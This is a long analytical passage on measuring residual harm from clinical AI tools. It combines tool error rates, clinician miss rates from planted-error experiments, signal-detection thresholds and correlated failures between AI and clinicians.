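| Source | Errors | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Norwegian study | 212 missed cancers | 122,969 examinations | 0.17% |
| | the same | 957 cancers | 22% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 84 major hallucinations | 12,999 sentences | 0.65% |
| | the same | 450 notes | at most 19% |

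In the Norwegian study, the tool gave hazardous advice in 0.17% of all examinations, which is its hazardous-advice rate. It gave hazardous advice in 22% of risky situations, meaning examinations where the woman had cancer. Cancer was present in 0.78% of examinations, and 0.78% × 22% = 0.17%. An analyst who used 22% as the hazardous-advice rate would overstate the residual rate more than a hundredfold.

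Converting a rate per decision into a rate per patient requires knowing how unsafe decisions are spread across patients, as well as how many decisions each patient goes through. In the hospital part of the November audit, 23% of decisions at admission were potentially unsafe, compared with 29% of the last decisions before discharge. Admissions had between four and five decisions on average. Among admissions in which the AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision. If unsafe decisions occurred at random, the figure would be closer to 70%, so they probably cluster in certain admissions.

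That result also shows that diagnostic accuracy can't substitute for the hazardous-advice rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the systems tested, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital cases, but 35.2% of those cases included a potentially unsafe decision.

### Why a rate per statement can't be multiplied by a miss rate per case

Suppose an experiment shows that doctors sign 40% of notes containing a major hallucination without correcting it. Multiplying this by the rate per sentence gives 0.65% × 40% = 0.26%, which looks like a residual rate but isn't one. Written out, the calculation is

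(false sentences / all sentences) × (flawed notes signed / flawed notes)

The first numerator counts sentences and the second denominator counts notes, so they don't cancel.

The calculation needs the share of notes with at least one major hallucination. A note had about 29 sentences on average, so if the false ones were scattered at random, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^29 = 17%

The residual rate would then be 17% × 40%, or about 7% of notes, 26 times the figure from the mismatched product. Even the 17% is probably too high, because the false sentences were clustered. One of the 18 versions of the prompt and workflow that the study tried produced 25 of the 84 false sentences. Counting the flawed notes directly is the only reliable way to get their share.

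Measuring the miss rate per sentence would make the multiplication valid, but the result would be the share of sentences that are false and go uncorrected. It would not measure how many patients have a wrong note, because a doctor who corrects one false sentence and overlooks another still signs a note with an error.

### Thresholds and case mix

Many tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers a warning. The software in most of the breast-screening studies rates each examination on a scale up to 10. In Zeng and colleagues' pooled results, raising the threshold from 3 to 9 cut false alarms from 71.83% of examinations to 10.77% but increased missed cancers from 0.02% to 0.12%. The software was equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue at both settings, but its rate of hazardous omissions differed sixfold. A published rate is therefore usable only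 if the hospital will run the tool at the same threshold.

The choice of cases matters as much. Wu and colleagues describe their cases as mostly not urgent but slightly perplexing, and warn that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward visits. The reviewers chose cases for their detail and clinical significance, so the cases are not a random sample even of questions to specialists. Klaus and MacCarthy overlook this when they write that GPT-5.5's answers about health could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. If one question in ten were as hard as these cases, and the model made severe errors on 8.9% of the hard questions and 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.8%. The 1% is invented, and finding the real figure would require testing the model on ordinary questions.

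The 1,000 variants don't solve this problem, because they are versions of the same 100 cases. The paper accounts for this repetition by treating each case and its variants as a single unit when calculating confidence intervals.

### Why a rate expires

A hazardous-advice rate applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, including its prompt. Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout and changed only the prompt and the steps around it. One rewritten prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 in a set of 25 notes. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 after another change that might seem safer, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note.

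Their best prompt for structured notes produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but with so few notes the true rate could be as high as 11%. The team also refined its prompts on the same transcripts it used to score them, so results could well be worse on new consultations. The sepsis tool's rate has the same weakness.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment led by Mount Sinai in which researchers gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions. Adding a brief safety reminder cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. A hospital could therefore change the rate substantially with a small edit to its tool's instructions, without changing the model.

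An update may also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the breast-screening studies, later versions of the software missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Zeng and colleagues compared different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the change.

The rate can even change during one patient's stay, depending on how the clinician responds to the tool. Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which an AI system had made an error and let the system continue after different kinds of feedback. The system fixed the error 24.8% of the time when it was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when the feedback explained the problem and the right action. But it made new, unrelated unsafe decisions within the next two stages in 30.2% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7%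 of those with a bare rejection. Some systems seem to have kept applying the correction after new test results had made it out of date. A rate measured on a tool working alone may therefore be wrong for a tool that clinicians correct as they use it.

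## Measuring how often clinicians miss hazardous advice

The miss rate is harder to measure than the tool's error rate, because measuring it requires clinicians as well as software. Hospital systems may log that a doctor followed a recommendation, but not whether the recommendation was hazardous. Researchers therefore usually write the wrong advice themselves, so that they know where every error is and can count how many the clinicians miss.

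### The planted-error experiment

In a planted-error experiment, clinicians work through a series of cases with advice that they believe comes from a working tool. The researchers put errors into the advice for some cases and leave it correct for others. Many experiments also include cases with no advice. Researchers assign cases to these conditions at random so that the hard cases aren't concentrated in one of them.

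In an early example with all three conditions, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that the student should have left out because it was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the dangerous medicine for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students could consult a drug reference, and the researchers told them to double-check the alerts because some had been wrong.

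| Alerts | Students who missed the dangerous medicine | Students who withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The last row contains two miss rates, one for each form of hazardous advice. Students went along with the lack of a necessary warning about a dangerous medicine 77.8% of the time. When a false alert recommended withholding a medicine the patient needed, they followed it 64.3% of the time. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference to either rate.

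The two rates are not fully separate, because every scenario with wrong alerts contained both errors. A false alert may have led a student to assume that the system had checked the whole list.

### Why a loss of accuracy can't replace a miss rate

Many experiments report how far accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. This looks like a miss rate, and both come as percentages, but a loss of accuracy is a difference between two error rates:

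**loss of accuracy = error rate after wrong advice − error rate in the comparison**

For the missing alerts in the prescribing experiment, the loss compared with no alerts was 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 percentage points. Suppose a hospital's system fails to warn about 10 dangerous prescriptions in every 1,000, and its doctors perform like these students:

```
using the miss rate:         10 × 77.8% = 7.8 per 1,000
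using the loss of accuracy:  10 × 28.7% = 2.9 per 1,000
```

Only the first figure is a residual rate. The other five prescriptions would also have got through without the system, but they still reach patients. The loss of accuracy is useful for a different calculation, which compares the tool with care without it.

Errors can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Missing alerts had the higher miss rate (78% against 64%), but false alerts caused about twice the loss of accuracy (57 points against 29). Students rarely withheld the safe medicine on their own, so the false alerts caused nearly all of those mistakes. They often overlooked the dangerous medicine with or without a system to help them.

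The size of a loss also depends on the baseline. The loss from missing alerts is 28.7 points compared with no alerts, but 69.5 points compared with correct alerts, because the second figure includes the benefit of a good warning. The choice of baseline matters less where good advice adds little. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026).

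When a study reports only a fall in accuracy, an analyst can add the comparison group's error rate to get the total error rate. An earlier experiment, from 2023, had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with help from a systematically biased AI model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite its main result, a fall in accuracy of 11.3 percentage points. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, so their error rate was 27.0%. With the biased model it was 27.0 + 11.3 = 38.3%, more than three times the size of the reported fall.

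Even the 38.3% is only a rough guide to the miss rate. It includes mistakes that had nothing to do with the model and any judgements on which the biased model was right. Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased model's output reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

### Recovering a miss rate from the trial of AI-trained physicians

A 2026 trial in *NEJM AI* takes more work to convert into a miss rate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half,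 the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

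Neither gap is a miss rate, and one reason is that three of the six cases in the flawed group had no errors in them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the accuracy on the flawed cases, *x*, follows from the average:

(90.5% + *x*) / 2 = 76.1%, so *x* = 61.7%

The physicians therefore got the diagnosis wrong in about 38% of the flawed cases. But many never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician puts the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT at about 70%. If the other 30% made mistakes at the control group's rate of 9.5%, those who did consult it must have been wrong about 51% of the time:

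70% × 51% + 30% × 9.5% ≈ 38%

The correct figure for the residual-rate formula depends on how the analyst counted the tool's errors. It is 38% if the hazardous-advice rate covers every case where the tool had wrong advice available, and 51% if the rate covers only advice that a physician opened. For a tool whose available advice is wrong in 5% of cases, the first method gives a residual rate of 5% × 38% = 1.9%, while multiplying by the 14-point loss would give 0.7%.

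All of these figures are approximate because they rest on two assumptions: that every wrong diagnosis was an accepted error, and that flawed advice in one case did not affect the physician's judgement in the next.

### How much miss rates vary

In an earlier experiment, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when given wrong advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.

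The radiologists were therefore wrong after 80%, 75% and 55% of the wrong suggestions. The true miss rates may be slightly lower, because a radiologist could reject the suggested grade but choose another wrong one. A department that applied the experts' rate to its trainees would still greatly underestimate how often they miss wrong suggestions.

| Experiment | Loss of accuracy | Share wrong after wrong advice |
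|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, missing alerts | 29 points against no alerts | 78% |
| Lyell and colleagues, false alerts | 57 points against no alerts | 64% |
| 457 clinicians, biased AI | 11 points against no AI | 38% |
| 44 physicians, flawed ChatGPT advice | 14 points against correct advice, over all six cases | about 38% |
| Radiologists, least experienced | about 60 points against correct advice | 80% |
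| Radiologists, most experienced | about 35 points against correct advice | 55% |

When the tool drafts text, researchers must also decide what counts as accepting an error. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages and planted errors in four. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. According to the epocrates summary, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error, a miss rate of 65% to 75%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

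Physicians sent only 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. At least a fifth of the time, then, they edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that assumed physicians had caught the error in every draft they edited would greatly underestimate the miss rate.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians did worse still. They detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

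Miss rates depend on the errors as well as on the clinicians. Researchers choose how obvious a planted error is, and almost any doctor will usually catch an absurd dose. The 44-physician trial's registration on MedPath specifies subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The intensive care simulation used extreme doses, so its 8% miss rate is weak evidence of how those doctors would have handled subtle errors. Timing also matters. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

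One remedy is to collect hazardous outputs that the tool actually produced in testing, mix them into ordinary advice and show them to the clinicians who will use the tool. This does not solve the problem of proportion. Wrong advice made up a third of the sepsis simulation and half of the flawed group's cases in the 44-physician trial, far more than clinicians should meet in practice. At the sepsis tool's measured rate of 1.9%, the simulation would have needed 4,000 decisions instead of 228 to include its 76 hazardous trials.

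### Advice that leaves something out

If the tool leaves out a necessary antibiotic, the clinician has to think of it unprompted, because the advice contains no wrong statement to reject. A clinician who reads every line carefully may agree with all of it and still miss the omission.

Omissions can be much harder for AI models to detect than added or altered facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one complete note and one in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. They tested eight ways of using an AI model as a judge to score the notes after reading the transcript of the consultation. Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly. The judges ranked 79% to 94% correctly when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

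The judges detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, whereas rewording their instructions did not produce usable detection. One version of the listing method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. With a list, the judge checks whether each fact is present instead of having to work out what is missing. A checklist of necessary actions might help a clinician in the same way, although even the improved judges missed most of the omissions.

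The evidence for clinicians is less clear. In the prescribing experiment, students missed more of the system's omissions than of its wrong warnings. But Fox and colleagues note that physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and suggest that the asymmetry they themselves measured may be characteristic of AI judges rather than of reviewing in general.

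Whether a clinician notices an omission may depend largely on whether they would have thought of the missing action anyway. The tool gives no help in these cases, so the error rate of unaided clinicians is a reasonable first guess at the lowest miss rate for omissions. In the prescribing experiment, students without alerts missed 49.1% of dangerous medicines. The miss rate when the tool omitted an alert was much higher, presumably because some students took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

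When the tool's advice leaves something out, researchers also need to check the final treatment. If a doctor accepts an incomplete plan and then adds the missing blood test, a system that logs only clicks on "accept" will wrongly count a miss. The prescribing experiment checked what the students had actually prescribed.

Few experiments report the two forms separately. The prescribing experiment does, but the 457-clinician study and the 44-physician trial mainly report overall accuracy, which combines all types of error. The mammography figures also don't separate suggestions that made a cancer look harmless from those that raised a false alarm. Most available miss rates come from wrong statements or a mixture, so they are awkward to use with the NOHARM benchmark, where most of the severe errors were omissions.

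### Strict and lenient reviewers

A clinician who rejected all advice would have a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate means little without the false-rejection rate. Signal detection theory describes how the two rates are related.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice looks wrong to the clinician to some degree. Hazardous advice tends to look more wrong than safe advice, but the two overlap, since a safe recommendation can be surprising and a hazardous one can look routine. The clinician rejects any advice that looks more wrong than a certain threshold. With a lower threshold, the clinician accepts fewer hazardous recommendations but also rejects more safe ones. The clinician can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only by getting better at telling hazardous advice from safe advice.

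If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, a single number measures that ability. It is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, written *d′* ("d-prime"):

***d′* = z(share of hazardous advice rejected) − z(share of safe advice rejected)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the sepsis simulation, doctors stopped 83% of the hazardous advice and 29% of the safe advice, which gives *d′* = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5. With *d′* fixed, the formula predicts how much hazardous and safe advice the same doctors would stop if they were stricter or more lenient. The last two columns apply those rates to 1,000 decisions, 19 of them with hazardous advice (the 1.9% rate).

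| Threshold | Safe advice rejected | Hazardous advice missed | Safe recommendations rejected | Hazardous recommendations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 41% | 98 | 8 |
| As in the simulation | 29% | 17% | 284 | 3 |
| Strict | 50% | 7% | 490 | 1 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one stops about seven more hazardous recommendations but also rejects almost 400 more safe ones. Few doctors would keep using a tool with that trade-off. When errors are rare, they seem more likely to drift towards the lenient threshold, where the miss rate is more than twice the one in the simulation.

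The theory also helps to explain why miss rates differ so much between experiments. The students in the prescribing experiment followed 64% of false alerts, whereas the intensive care doctors accepted 17% of hazardous advice. But the students were also much more lenient, overriding only 8.3% of correct alerts. Together, the students' two rates give a *d′* of about 1.0. If the doctors had rejected safe advice as rarely, they would have missed 45% of the hazardous advice, according to the formula. More than half of the gap between 64% and 17% would then come from the doctors' greater strictness, and the rest from their better ability to spot errors.

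This comparison is rough because the tasks were very different and one pair of rates isn't enough to test the bell-curve assumption. Researchers could test it by asking clinicians to rate their confidence in each decision, which would show how the two rates change together as the threshold moves.

If a study measures how often clinicians detect false statements but not how often they reject correct ones (the false-rejection rate), it can't show why they missed errors. The junior clinicians who found none of GPT-4o's false statements may have been unable to recognise them or reluctant to challenge anything. Training in medical knowledge would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

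The same uncertainty affects trials of warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the 44-physician trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's.

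A traffic light that is usually right gives physicians new information and should improve their *d′*. But a warning that only made them stricter could also raise the share of correct responses when half the recommendations are wrong. In the table above, moving from the lenient threshold to the one in the simulation raises that share from 74% to 77% if half the advice is hazardous, but lowers it from 89% to 71% if only 1.9% is. Separate results for the flawed and sound cases would show which effect the warning had.

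### Measuring misses in everyday care

Studies of tools in use could avoid the artificial errors and proportions, but few collect the necessary data. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that compared such tools with usual care or non-AI decision support. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool, overrode it or relied on it. Only two specified safety outcomes in advance, and the safety information mostly concerned technical faults or side effects that patients reported.

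The review's search ended in June 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 Kenyan study, which found a miss rate of 58%. That study required both physicians' judgments of the advice and a record of what clinicians did with it. A log of overrides would supply only the record.

Researchers can also measure misses by comparing a model's drafts with the final versions to see which of the model's own errors doctors corrected. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October, reports a trial that did this in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

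| Error in the AI draft | Errors | Corrected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 73% |

The same doctors reviewed both kinds of error, but they missed wrongly expanded abbreviations at four times the rate of claims with no basis in the chart. An unsupported claim probably stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something the chart does contain, so it can read naturally. Counting edits would have hidden this difference, since doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts.

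With only 22 errors of each type, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 7% to 39% for additions and 52% to 87% for abbreviations. They would be wider if several errors came from the same draft. The average of the two rates, 45%, applies only to a model that makes both types of error equally often.

These rates also cover errors of every severity. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records written for physicians, so the trial gives no miss rate for errors that would endanger a child. Doctors may correct those errors more reliably if they concentrate on what could do harm, though the junior clinicians in the study Ashoo describes showed no sign of doing so.

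## Cases that are hard for both the tool and the clinician

A decision-support tool and the clinician who uses it can both miss a rare disease that produces misleading test results. Shared difficulty is the positive dependence between their errors that occurs because the same cases are hard for both. It can make the residual rate several times higher than the product of the tool's average error rate and the clinician's average miss rate, even when both averages are measured carefully.

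### The residual rate as an average over cases

Let *x* be a case, h(x) the chance that the tool gives hazardous advice in that case, and m(x) the chance that the clinician would accept that advice. The chance that both happen is h(x)m(x), and the residual rate is the average of this product over all cases.

Multiplying two overall rates gives something different, the average of h times the average of m. To find the gap, call the averages H and M and write each chance as its average plus a deviation: h(x) = H + a(x) and m(x) = M + b(x). Then

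h(x)m(x) = HM + H·b(x) + M·a(x) + a(x)b(x)

Deviations from an average cancel out over all the cases, so the two middle terms disappear when averaged. That leaves

**residual rate = average h × average m + covariance of h and m**

The covariance is the average of a(x)b(x). It is positive if the tool tends to go wrong in cases where clinicians miss more than usual, and negative if it tends to go wrong where they miss less. It is zero if there is neither tendency, which includes any situation where the tool's chance of error or the clinicians' chance of a miss is the same in every case. The product of the two average rates is exact only when the covariance is zero.

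In an invented example, 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of hazardous advice, h | 1% | 16% | 4% |
| Chance that the clinician misses it, m | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Both | 0.05% | 6.4% | 1.32% |

The product of the averages is 4% × 12% = 0.48%, but the true residual rate is 1.32%, nearly three times as high. The covariance supplies the missing 0.84 percentage points:

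0.8 × (1% − 4%)(5% − 12%) + 0.2 × (16% − 4%)(40% − 12%) = 0.84%

In 10,000 decisions, the tool gives hazardous advice 400 times, 320 of them in hard cases, and clinicians accept 132 of the 400. Their miss rate for this tool is therefore 33%, and this is the rate to use when estimating residual harm. The 12% average is also correct, but it is what an experiment would find if researchers planted errors evenly across all cases.

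The reverse pattern makes the product too high. Suppose the tool does well in hard cases but sometimes misreads a unit in easy ones and recommends ten times the usual dose of a common drug. Clinicians still miss 5% of errors in easy cases and 40% in hard ones, but the tool now gives hazardous advice in 4.75% of easy cases and 1% of hard ones. The averages are still 4% and 12%, so the product is still 0.48%. The true rate is

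0.8 × 4.75% × 5% + 0.2 × 1% × 40% = 0.27%

Someone who knows only the averages can't tell these two tools apart, although one lets through almost five times as much hazardous advice as the other.

Dividing cases into groups helps only to the extent that each group is uniform. The first tool's hard cases, for example, might be a mixture, with h at 4% and m at 20% in half of them, and h at 28% and m at 60% in the other half. The hard group's averages would still be 16% and 40%, but the residual rate would rise from 1.32% to 1.8%, because h and m also vary together within the group. Such variation is realistic, since even among the four sepsis scenarios, clinicians' own hazardous choices ranged from 2.5% to 54% of the risky data points.

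### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. If each version failed once in 1,000 runs and the failures were independent, any two would fail together once in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27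 programs on a million more tests and checked the results against a program they trusted.

No single program failed in as many as 1% of tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The students made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one way three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

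The explanation had appeared a year earlier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers and consider what proportion of their programs would fail on each input. Call that proportion θ(x). Two programs drawn at random from the population both fail on input *x* with chance θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

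chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so two programs from the same population will on average fail together more often than the product of their failure rates implies, unless every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins share the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

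The effect can be huge when failures are rare, even though one percentage point looks harmless. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, but it would be more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently.

That theory covers programs developed by the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods, where an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two different versions could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

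A clinician and an AI tool differ far more than two programs do, so Littlewood and Miller's version applies to them. That version does not fix the sign of the covariance, which can be determined only from data on the clinician and the tool together.

### A mammogram reader with computer help

Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to breast screening. They considered only women who had cancer, so a failure means the reader did not recall the woman for more tests. They compared two ways of modelling the reader and the software.

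Their parallel model follows the intended procedure, in which the reader searches the films alone and then looks at whatever the software has marked. A sign of cancer goes unexamined only if both overlook it. The reader may also examine it and wrongly judge it harmless, which gives

P(cancer missed) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

The first term is the product of the tool's and the reader's chances of overlooking the sign, plus their covariance. Strigini and colleagues did not expect the covariance to be zero. They thought the model had a more basic problem because noticing and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, so nobody can measure the chances of failing at each separately. Readers may also judge a feature differently if the tool has marked it.

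Their sequential model drops these assumptions. It uses the formula for the clinician's total failure rate, with one term for cases where the software fails and one for cases where it succeeds, but applies it separately to each class of case and then averages over the classes. They illustrate it with invented but realistic figures:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in a trial | 80% | 20% |
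| Share in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails if the software has failed | 18% | 90% |
| Reader fails if the software has succeeded | 14% | 40% |

Readers miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. The trial has a larger share of difficult cancers than practice does, so its overall failure rate is 23.5%, compared with 18.9% in practice. An analyst can correct for this by weighting the rate for each class by that class's share in practice, but cannot do so from the trial's overall rate alone.

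The software and the reader both fail on 4.8% of these cancers. Multiplying the software's average failure rate (10.4%) by the reader's average failure rate when the software fails (25.2%) gives only 2.6%, because it leaves out the covariance between the two rates.

The model can also show which improvement to the software would help most. Strigini and colleagues compare cutting the software's failures tenfold in easy cases with doing the same in difficult ones.

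| Version of the software | Software's failure rate in practice | Reader's failure rate in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The software version that is better on difficult cancers prevents about eight times as many missed cancers as the version that is better on easy ones, because the reader finds most easy cancers anyway. A buyer comparing the software on its own would still choose the version that is better on easy cancers, since it has the lowest failure rate.

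The reason lies in a quantity that the paper writes as t(x). It is the reader's failure rate when the software fails minus the rate when it succeeds. It is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. With it, the reader's failure rate splits into three parts:

| Part of the reader's failure rate | Value in practice |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate when the software succeeds | 16.6% |
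| Average software failure rate × average t | 0.9% |
| Covariance of software failure rate and t | 1.4% |
| Total | 18.9% |

Readers would miss 16.6% of cancers even with perfect software. The software's failures add 2.3 percentage points, more than half of which come from the covariance.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a large t(x) has two possible explanations. Readers may depend heavily on the software's marks in that class of cases. Or the class may mix easier cancers that readers and the software both usually find with harder ones that both usually miss, and the marks may make no difference to either kind. Improving the software would help only if the first explanation is right, and it may take a much larger trial to find out which one is. t(x) also doesn't measure the benefit of having the software compared with not having it. It would be zero for readers who had stopped trusting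 the marks, even if the marks still distracted them.

### How much the errors overlap

The largest direct comparison is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), in which five language models diagnosed 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed on an online platform. The models and physicians did not see each other's answers, so this was parallel reading. Each could list several possible diagnoses, and a miss here means that the right one was not among the top five.

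Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the best model missed it in 34%. The paper stresses how well the two complement each other, since physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. That share is substantial, but physicians did worse on these cases than they did overall, where they listed the right diagnosis 51% of the time.

The published percentages are enough to estimate the double-fault rate. For the best model it is 34% × 70%, or about 24%.

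| Pair | Each misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician, best model | 49%, 34% | 17% | about 24% |
| One physician, weakest model | 49%, 54% | 26% | about 34% |
| Five physicians combined, best model | 22%, 34% | 7% | about 15% |

The covariance is positive in every row, at seven or eight percentage points. Combining five physicians' answers lowered the double-fault rate, but the ratio of that rate to the product of the two error rates rose from 1.4 to 2. A good team solves most of the ordinary cases, and the cases it still misses are more often ones the model also gets wrong.

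A physician and a model were less likely to agree on a top diagnosis when both were wrong than they were in general, so comparing their answers would reveal many of the cases that both got wrong.

These figures come from models available in 2024, and from cases that editors selected partly for their teaching value. A newer and much smaller study found a similar pattern. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems and eight physicians on 150 synthetic primary care consultations in Polish. The maker of one of the systems, Doctorina, ran the study. In eight cases, all five systems got the main diagnosis wrong. In seven of those, every physician who was given the case was wrong too, although physicians were wrong only 43% of the time overall.

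Eight cases are very few, and shared difficulty is not the only possible explanation for them. If everyone disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong or the case may not contain enough information. The results would look the same, so reviewers should recheck cases where both the tool and the clinician were marked wrong before counting them.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 cancers from an Australian breast screening programme in which two radiologists read every examination separately. A panel reviewed each woman's earlier films, which both radiologists had passed as normal, and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to action. The better of two AI models missed 17% of these cancers and 10% of the others. It also did worse on cancers that two expert radiologists had marked in different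 positions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to the two radiologists could find more than 82% of the cancers they now miss. That doesn't follow if the AI read the later films on which the cancer was eventually found, as the description of the data suggests, because the tumour would usually have been easier to see by then. Even so, cancers that two radiologists had once missed were harder than average for the AI, which supports the idea that some cancers are hard for both.

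Radiologists also find some of the same cancers hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 418,041 women in which radiologists reading alone found 73% of cancers and double reading found 85%. If two readers' misses were independent, together they would notice 93%. Some of the shortfall may come from the discussions that settle disagreements, in which a pair can dismiss a correct suspicion.

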